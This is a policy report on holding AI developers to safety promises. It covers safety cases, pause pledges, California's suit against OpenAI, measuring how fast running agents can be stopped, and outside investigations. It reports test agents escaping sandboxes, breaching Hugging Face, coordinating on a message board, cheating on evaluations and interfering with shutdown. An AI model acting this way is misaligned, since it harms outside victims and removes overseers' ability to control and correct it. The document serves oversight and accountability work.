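A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas platforms submit safety cases to a regulator after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer could also rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

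The argument from incapability is no longer available for agents that have already broken into other companies' servers. The argument from good behaviour is weak for models that cheat on tests, so a developer testing agents like OpenAI's would have to rely mainly on controls. Its main claim might be that no test agent can affect an outside computer. That could depend on the following claims:

- The test environment blocks all outside connections. The evidence would be attempts to get out by a skilled team with enough time and no stake in the result.
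- Agents cannot change the environment's settings. The evidence would be a list of every account they can use and what each one permits.
- If an agent gets out anyway, staff will notice and halt it before it does serious harm. The evidence would be timed exercises.

OpenAI's records from the summer contradict at least two of these, because staff let a test continue after the June alert and agents later took control of an internal service. If OpenAI had written such a safety case and treated those events as refutations, it would have had to withdraw the main claim and stop testing until it had new evidence. Instead, it resumed testing two days later. A safety case would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the tests had been responsible for updating it.

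A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it reassures people. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the work was riddled with errors and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers have much shorter track records but are similarly tempted to assume their systems are safe. The people who write the case will usually want the test to go ahead, so the case needs a reader who will look for flaws in it.

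### Pledges to pause

Anthropic once had one of the industry's more checkable commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. The policy tied required safeguards to levels of capability, so continuing without those safeguards would have broken the pledge. Anthropic still made most of the judgements itself, including whether a model had reached the next level.

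A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public is no safer. But the new condition is much harder to check, because an outsider would have to know how far ahead Anthropic was of models that its competitors might not have released. A regulator may learn more from the roadmaps and risk reports the company now publishes than from the old pledge, but they are poor substitutes for a commitment to stop.

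Transformer's headline for its report on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), proved premature. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 25 September, it announced a broader pause in most training, testing and tool-assisted use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That pause lasted less than a week, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of California's complaint.

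OpenAI may have finished the necessary work in that time. But it made restarting training depend on its own confidence, which outsiders cannot check. A better condition would have listed the safeguards required and the tests they had to pass beforehand.

The pauses delayed OpenAI's work in a competitive market, so they are evidence that the company can decide to stop that work. They do not show that it can halt an agent that is already acting. In a planned pause, staff choose the moment and shut down the runs they know about. In July, a full halt took OpenAI nine days, partly because it found one running version of the model late. A regulator should not accept a pause as proof of containment.

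### When a safety statement acquires legal force

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads people. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists a late amendment that exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

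Both conditions of the exemption matter. Suppose a large developer announces in May that its test agents cannot reach the internet, relying on a careful engineering review. If the review is wrong, the exemption probably protects the company. Now suppose the company repeats the statement in July, after an alert has shown an agent online. The executive who approves the announcement may honestly not know about the alert, but a court could still find it unreasonable to repeat the claim without asking the engineers. Keeping the evidence behind its claims makes a company easier to prove wrong, but also helps it show that it acted reasonably.

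SB 53 also rewards vague drafting, because it lets companies write their own frameworks and then holds them to the text. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Ambiguity makes it harder to show that a company misled anyone about its compliance. Regulators could reduce the incentive to write vaguely by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

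The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power over deceptive business practices. It can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

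The FTC is now investigating the AI industry. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, writes that the inquiry followed the Hugging Face breach, while Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. Opening one doesn't establish that any company deceived anyone.

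Anthropic's planned stock market listing falls under the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to the documents an American company uses to offer its shares. If those documents contain an untrue statement about an important fact, or leave out a fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading, investors who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The law's special protection for companies' forecasts does not cover initial offerings. An executive might therefore be more careful about writing "our agents cannot leave their test environment" in an offering document than in a blog post.

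However, investor protection does little for a hospital or a wiki that an agent damages. A company can satisfy securities law by warning investors that its agents may escape, without making an escape less likely. Such warnings may still help regulators, who can compare them with the company's more confident statements to customers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit is the most direct attempt so far to hold a developer to its safety promises. California Attorney General Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. All of its claims remain allegations.

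The complaint describes the following assurances as misleading:

- OpenAI implemented appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly and kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.
- Its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage.

The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed protections while training and testing them, and missed or ignored signs of escape before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire, these included the continuous monitoring called for in OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

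That last allegation may be the easiest to prove, because a court can compare a written procedure with what staff did. "Robust" and "appropriate" are much vaguer, and even "constant oversight" could mean several things. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI could argue that it promised precautions but never guaranteed they would work. The state would probably reply that a company can't advertise precautions it knows to be failing.

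According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that its own investigators made the connection and then contacted Hugging Face. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, but the complaint makes OpenAI sound more passive than the report does.

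The suit relies on two older laws. Lecher explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The second is the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, here the alleged danger to everyone whose systems are connected to the internet. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53.

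Bonta wants an order that would end the alleged nuisance and change OpenAI's practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. NPR refers to "monetary damages", but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and "equitable relief", meaning remedies such as court orders.

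The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 at $2,500 per violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

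OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for an industry-wide problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges the company answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Myrow, OpenAI denies stonewalling, says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

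The lawsuit may produce useful evidence even if the state loses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of documents before trial could generate a fuller account of what happened. Myrow points out that a settlement could end that process early. If the state wins or settles, an order worded like the table above would give the court something to check, whereas an order to maintain "adequate safeguards" would repeat the problem with the original promises.

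### The case for voluntary commitments

There is a reasonable case for voluntary commitments. On 4 September, the legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois asked developers to agree on a joint pacing framework with independent verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the pact to replace legislation. A voluntary standard is easier to revise than a statute; the companies in the White House accord, for example, can update theirs whenever they meet. Companies may also be more willing to share what went wrong if they don't expect a fine.

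The record of 2026 gives only modest support to the argument that voluntary commitments are faster than legislation. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and the companies gave themselves until the end of the year to hire auditors. California's governor had already signed two laws on independent evaluation and audits on 9 September, according to The Standard. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because the legislature had been working on those bills since before the breach.

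Flexibility helped companies at least as much as it helped the public. OpenAI could pause within days of an incident without waiting for a regulator, which is an advantage, but it could also restart when it chose, and Anthropic could rewrite a pledge that no longer suited it.

Candour is the strongest part of the case. Fischer and Presta credit OpenAI with publishing a report on the Hugging Face breach and allowing an outside investigation, and Anthropic with publishing a comprehensive report on its own incidents. Their article also describes less candid conduct. When Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside firm's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The attack that OpenAI described most fully was one Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian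 government about another attack, which few outsiders could have seen. Its voluntary disclosures of lesser incidents in September are a partial exception, although they followed weeks of press coverage.

OpenAI no longer defends a purely voluntary system. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for binding national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and may prefer one federal law to separate state laws. Even so, it asked Congress to require several measures that it would soon promise voluntarily at the White House.

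## What would show that a running agent can be stopped?

An operator can show that it can stop an agent by halting one under realistic conditions, measuring how long all of the agent's activity takes to end, and repeating the test often enough to support the reliability the operator claims. A planned pause in training is much weaker evidence.

### What has to stop

Suppose an online shop runs 200 copies of an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. One morning the copies start refunding customers who never complained. A manager clicks "stop" and the chat windows close, but a good deal may still be going on:

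- The model may still be working through a complaint on a server.
- Refunds may be waiting in a queue, and a scheduled task may start the agent again at midnight.
- The agent may have started other agents, such as one that arranges returns with a courier.
- The shop's payment key still works for anything that holds a copy of it.
- The bank is processing refunds the agent has already ordered, and couriers are on their way to customers' homes.

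To halt new actions, the shop has to stop the model, clear the queue and the schedule, and find any other agents that the agent started. To withdraw the agent's authority, it has to cancel the payment key and every other password or permission, so that further attempts fail. To undo the effects, it has to recall the payments and turn the couriers round.

The shop can do any one of these without the others. If it halts the agents it knows about but leaves the key valid, a forgotten copy could keep issuing refunds. If it cancels the key but leaves the agents running, they can still promise customers money by email, and nobody can unsend those emails.

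Participants in NIST's May workshop also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many tools and connected services, ExecutiveGov reports. In his slides for the workshop, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) adds that AI systems create credentials that never appear in the inventories responders use. Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, recommends listing every such credential, giving each a human owner, and testing the procedure for cancelling it. The slides contain no figures on how common the problem is, but the advice is reasonable because an organization can't cancel credentials it doesn't know about.

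Stopping an agent can also do damage. Saul warns that it may corrupt the data of systems that depend on the agent, and that companies that improvise can do themselves more harm than the attacker did. In the shop, a halt at the wrong moment might leave an order marked "refunded" when no money has moved. If a hospital group stopped its purchasing agent, someone would have to order the syringes by hand. A test should therefore also check what state the halt leaves everything else in, and whether staff can take over the work.

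### Who can stop it

The answer depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Halting new actions | Withdrawing authority | Undoing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers | The developer can refuse the agent's requests; the operator can switch off its own agent | The operator cancels the credentials it issued; owners of outside systems can block the agent | The operator, with the bank, supplier or other party affected |
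| On machines a customer controls | The customer, or the cloud company that rents it the machines | As above | As above |
| Anywhere, because anyone can download it | Whoever runs each copy, or that person's cloud company | Mostly the owners of the systems the agent reaches | Mostly the affected parties, who may not know whose agent it was |

An agent that uses a hosted model needs a new response from the developer's servers to choose each next step. The developer can therefore halt the agent by withholding responses, although other software may still carry out tasks the agent has already queued. But if the developer shuts off a whole model because one shop's agent is mishandling refunds, it also cuts off every hospital that uses the same model to order supplies.

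IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who should control the switch when AI is built into business software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. The two companies should settle this in their contract, because arguing about it during an incident would add to the damage. A simple arrangement would let either company halt the agent but require both to agree before it restarts.

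The affected party sometimes acts first. In July, Hugging Face protected itself by cutting off the agents' access to its servers, but it couldn't stop them inside OpenAI's systems.

Nobody can recall every copy of a model that anyone can download, so the developer of an open model can't truthfully claim that it could stop all the agents built on it. An operator can make that claim, but only about the copies it runs. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that helps businesses monitor agents, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

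### Measuring the stopping time

The stopping time is the sum of four stages:

stopping time = time to detect + time to decide + time to withdraw access + time for remaining activity to finish

A rough estimate of the damage starts with the number of actions the agents take in that time:

actions ≈ copies × actions per minute × minutes

The shop's 200 copies each take three actions a minute, or 600 a minute in total. The table shows what happens if the shop needs 35 minutes to stop them.

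| Stage | Minutes | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: an employee notices the odd refunds | 15 | 9,000 |
| Decide: a manager confirms the problem and orders a halt | 10 | 6,000 |
| Withdraw access: staff stop the copies and cancel the payment key | 4 | 2,400 |
| Finish: the remaining tasks run out | 6 | 3,600 |
| Total | 35 | 21,000 |

Most of the 21,000 actions will be harmless, such as looking up an order. If one in 50 is a wrong refund averaging €40, the shop will have paid out €16,800 in 420 wrong refunds. The estimate for the last two stages is probably too high, because some copies will stop before others. But it will be too low if the agents have started more agents that nobody counted.

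An operator that promises to halt its agents "within minutes" may be counting only the time it takes to withdraw access, which is four of the 35 minutes in the shop example. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity ten days after the first recorded action, so withdrawing access faster would have made little difference to Hugging Face. The operator should therefore report the time each stage takes separately.

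A timed shutdown test also has to define when timing ends. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. Those two conditions define the end point well, provided the operator also applies them to any agents the first one started. The article also recommends giving agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop.

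Some harm happens too fast for a person to stop it. Vallas's *Containing AI agents of chaos* describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent wiped the company's customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for a security firm and argues for equipment that can quickly cut systems off, so he has an interest in the story. But no manager could have noticed the problem and ordered a halt in nine seconds, so only a limit already in place that blocked the deletion would have saved the data.

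A regulator should therefore read the stopping time alongside the list of actions the agent cannot undo. The hospital group's payment limit caps its losses at €240,000 a day even if nobody notices a fault until morning. A fast stop helps most against harm that builds up, such as thousands of small refunds or a break-in that lasts for days.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial regulators faced the problem of stopping automated systems long before AI agents were common. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how trading software failed on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The order settled the SEC's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

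In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 disabled the count, and Knight never retested the code.

Knight's new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened, seven servers handled the signal correctly. The eighth ran the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

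Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of trades building up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running the old code too, which made the problem worse.

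Knight's technicians could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault, but the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to do so. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies when losses exceeded a limit. For an agent, the equivalent guidance would be a written rule that specifies who can order a halt and requires them to do so before they look for the cause.

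The SEC relied on its market access rule, adopted in 2010, which applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must:

- set credit and capital limits in advance, and have controls designed to block orders that would exceed them;
- have controls designed to block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates;
- keep a written description of their controls and review at least once a year whether they work;
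- have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks but sets no maximum stopping time. The SEC treated the lack of guidance on disconnecting as part of the violation. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule had been in force for about a year by then, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the SEC found this certification inadequate.

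A similar rule for agents would have a large advantage over a promise to react quickly, because a limit set in advance applies before anyone notices a problem. But the rule would need to include a test of what happens when something fails. Otherwise a developer could just list its controls and certify them, as Knight did.

Knight's software was also much simpler than an agent. It repeated one mistake and could not look for another route to the market. An agent may try something else when an action is blocked, so cutting one connection may not stop it.

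### What drills can prove

The arithmetic for drills is the same as for test runs. An operator that has run 30 drills without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below about 10%. To claim a rate below 1%, it needs about 300 such drills. One failure in those 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

At one drill a week, 300 drills would take nearly six years. An operator could automate the technical part, such as halting copies and cancelling test credentials, and run it daily, completing 300 runs in about ten months. But it can't ask its staff to rehearse a realistic emergency every day, so it will probably have strong evidence about its equipment and weak evidence about whether people will notice a problem and order a halt in time. A regulator should ask for the two sets of results separately, particularly since Knight lost so much time to human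 decisions.

The drills also have to be independent. If an operator halts the same copies on the same machines 300 times in an afternoon, one hidden fault could affect every result, and the operator would learn little about stopping a different model under heavier load. The count should start again after any change that could affect stopping, such as a new model, a new tool or a large increase in the number of copies.

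The operator should report the slowest drill and explain it, because an average can hide the most important result. If 29 drills take four minutes and one takes 90, the average is just under seven minutes. A scheduled task might have restarted the agent during the slow drill, or the only employee with permission to cancel the key might have been on a plane. Even a few drills can reveal faults like these, and that may be their main value, because 30 drills are too few to prove that failures are rare.

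Real incidents may be harder than drills. Staff who expect a drill know what to look for, so they have little left to detect or decide. In the shop, an announced drill would measure only the last ten minutes and about 6,000 actions, compared with 35 minutes and 21,000 actions in a real incident. Staff may also be reluctant to order a real halt when the cause is unclear and stopping is expensive. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the June alert.

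The operator may not know everything that is running. OpenAI, for example, found a version of its model that its shutdown had missed. A drill that halts only the copies on a list can't reveal any that the list omits.

Homeland Security Newswire argues that drills must involve agents working as a team, because testing agents one at a time can miss what several can do together. The way OpenAI's agents used their message board supports this argument. A test also should not depend on the agent's cooperation, because in some experiments models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

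Operators can make drills more like real incidents by holding some without notice, outside office hours and with the full number of copies of the agent running. They should still use an isolated replica of the system, where a failed halt can't hurt anyone, so drills will always differ somewhat from real incidents. Records of real incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. For example, AISI's team contained the problem in its July test within an hour, and nobody had rehearsed the response for a regulator, though this is only one case.

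### Official requirements to have a stop

Lawmakers have mostly required developers or operators to have a way to stop AI, without specifying how fast it must work or how to prove that it works.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The people who oversee such a system must, where appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement is useful because a badly timed halt can cause harm. However, Article 14 sets no time limit and doesn't specifically mention queued tasks or credentials. Like the other high-risk rules, it has been postponed and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner might never have to comply.

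California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further for the largest models. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The shutdown would have had to cover the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

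SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have applied to models in training, where many of the 2026 failures occurred, and it sensibly left out copies the developer no longer controlled. But the bill did not define "promptly", so lawyers could have argued over whether the nine days OpenAI needed in July qualified. When Newsom vetoed it, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

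Two members of the House of Representatives revived the idea with the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would also have to be able to block suspicious accounts and disable individual capabilities. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in an emergency, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order, and officials could check the result through audits, operational data or inspections.

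Of these proposals, the bill is the most detailed about what a company must be able to switch off, but it would not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. On 26 November the bill was still in committee.

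In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use a kill-switch law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and then stop trying.

He is probably right about speed, because the department would have to establish that an incident qualified and consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before issuing an order. The shop's agents would take 36,000 actions during one hour of consultation. A government order would be more useful for an incident that lasts days, or for keeping a system off after its developer has halted it. The danger of a false baseline is greatest if companies only have to state that a switch exists. A standard based on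 measured stopping times would be harder to meet with paperwork alone, and regulators could tighten it as companies improved.

In *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (January 2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute proposed two criteria for judging whether an organisation is ready for an AI incident. The first, observability, is how far people can follow, in real time, the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and the data moving through it. The second, controllability, is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour as the situation requires.

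| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal: staff can understand the problem and contain it quickly | Limited control: staff can see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **Not observable** | Limited observation: staff can intervene but not find the cause, so they may stop too much | Unmanaged: staff can do neither |

These criteria match the stages of the stopping time fairly well. Better observability should shorten the time to detect a problem and decide what to do, and better controllability should shorten the time to withdraw access and stop whatever is still running. Until the alert of 19 July, OpenAI was closest to limited observation, because it could halt its tests but had not noticed what the agents were doing.

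The Institute prefers partial stops to full ones. For example, if one of an agent's outside connections causes trouble, the operator should cut that connection and let the rest of the work continue. This would suit a hospital, where a full stop might delay supplies. It is riskier when nobody knows the cause, since the operator may isolate the wrong part. The Institute acknowledges that deciding how much of an AI system to isolate is difficult. It would be reasonable to stop everything when a pause would do little harm, then restore the parts that staff have checked. A hospital that can't safely stop the whole agent should plan a partial stop in advance and include it in its drills.

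The Institute also imagines a second AI system that judges incidents and chooses what to contain. This could save minutes when agents act faster than people can, but the second system would also need testing and someone able to overrule it. The document is a conceptual framework and gives no figures for an acceptable level of observability or controllability, so a regulator would have to set its own.

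### Before the agent restarts

Stopping agents is of limited use if they escape again soon after the restart, as OpenAI's did in July. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has separate practices for shutting down unwanted activity and for deciding when to resume operation.

According to the National Law Review's summary of the guidance, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs during an incident, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials the agents accessed. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should cover monitoring that fails or is tampered with. Without working monitoring, an operator doesn't know whether its agents need stopping.

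Before a restart, the guidance recommends that operators:

- rebuild the model, its software and its settings from versions they have verified;
- fix or report the weaknesses the agent used;
- confirm that monitoring, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work;
- check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- record the decision to resume and the risk that remains.

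Operators should restart only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident during training, operators should also recover in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

These checks are sensible, but OpenAI's experience in July suggests that two of them need more than the guidance describes. Replaying the earlier incident would have shown whether OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents went on to find new ones. An operator also needs to test the repaired limits with new attempts to get past them. Approval by senior leaders depends on what they know, and OpenAI's leaders lacked important information about the message board in July. The record of the decision should list the evidence the leaders saw and any earlier alerts that nobody had explained.

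An operator can also restart in stages. If the shop brought back five copies of its refund agent instead of 200, the same fault and 35-minute delay would produce 525 actions instead of 21,000. The shop could add copies as it gained confidence in the repair, and repeat the drill before returning to full scale.

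## Who can check a developer's evidence?

A developer that reports a four-minute shutdown drill also owns the logs behind that figure. Several kinds of reviewer could check those logs, but none now working on AI combines full access, independence and the power to publish its findings.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to publish or compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Potentially everything | Weak, since the company can dismiss them | High | The company decides what to publish; the law protects some reports to authorities |
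| Hired or invited evaluator | Whatever the agreement allows | Depends on funding and other business | High, but few people | Can usually publish, subject to redactions; cannot compel |
| Licensed auditor | In Illinois from 2028, all materials reasonably needed | The developer chooses and pays | Mostly untested | The developer must publish a redacted report |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Mostly by agreement with developers | Free of company money, but not of politics | High | Can publish; usually cannot compel |
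| Independent accident investigator | None exists for AI; in aviation, very wide | Strong | Would have to recruit | In aviation, can do both |
| Outside researchers and victims | Public traces and their own systems | Strong, though victims may have claims to pursue | Varies | Can publish; can compel only through a court |

Staff are the best-informed checkers, but they can lose their jobs. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the episode may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. Illinois's new AI law would help a little. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers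 must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and give directors a quarterly summary.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside check so far is METR's study of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI asked for the study and on 29 July agreed the terms with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, but METR's copy of the report describes him as contracting with METR. Redwood therefore took part in a joint investigation rather than providing a second opinion.

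OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, the dates virtually all the data came from. The team agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, what they did and why, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. A regulator deciding whether testing could resume would have wanted outside evidence on all three.

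The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first it had about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents wrote and did, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped, so the team had about 1,300 in all, each including the model's unedited reasoning. It also had 1.2 million entries from the board, many of them fragments of files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It also couldn't query the main model, although OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

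Wijk and colleagues say the extra visits substantially improved their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. The investigation would have been much weaker if it had stopped after two days and used a sample chosen by the company. To test the final sample, the team picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the sample included the agents that wrote them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

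About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on Sol. Once the attack accelerated on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. In their written reasoning, they treated the attack as unethical and outside their task, but also as useful to the other agents. The team concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked rather than to steal answers.

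The team could not rule out that it had missed falsified entries in the transcripts, and it found that agents had exchanged some messages outside the main board. It did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had included all three questions in its outline of a full investigation, which it published the day before it agreed the terms. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

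Another weakness is that the team of three could not read all the data, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the team missed for some time, and often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one. A future investigation should at least repeat the main analyses with another developer's model.

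### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the METR–Redwood team each published an account, based on different evidence.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own servers' logs | Its own systems, agents' records and staff | Transcripts, board entries and interviews, all provided by OpenAI |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | May onwards | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
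| The agents' aim | Mapping out what they could do | In July, "solving the evaluation problem" | Learning how the scoring program worked |
| Main gap | Events inside OpenAI | No outside check of much of the account | Safeguards, response and repairs |

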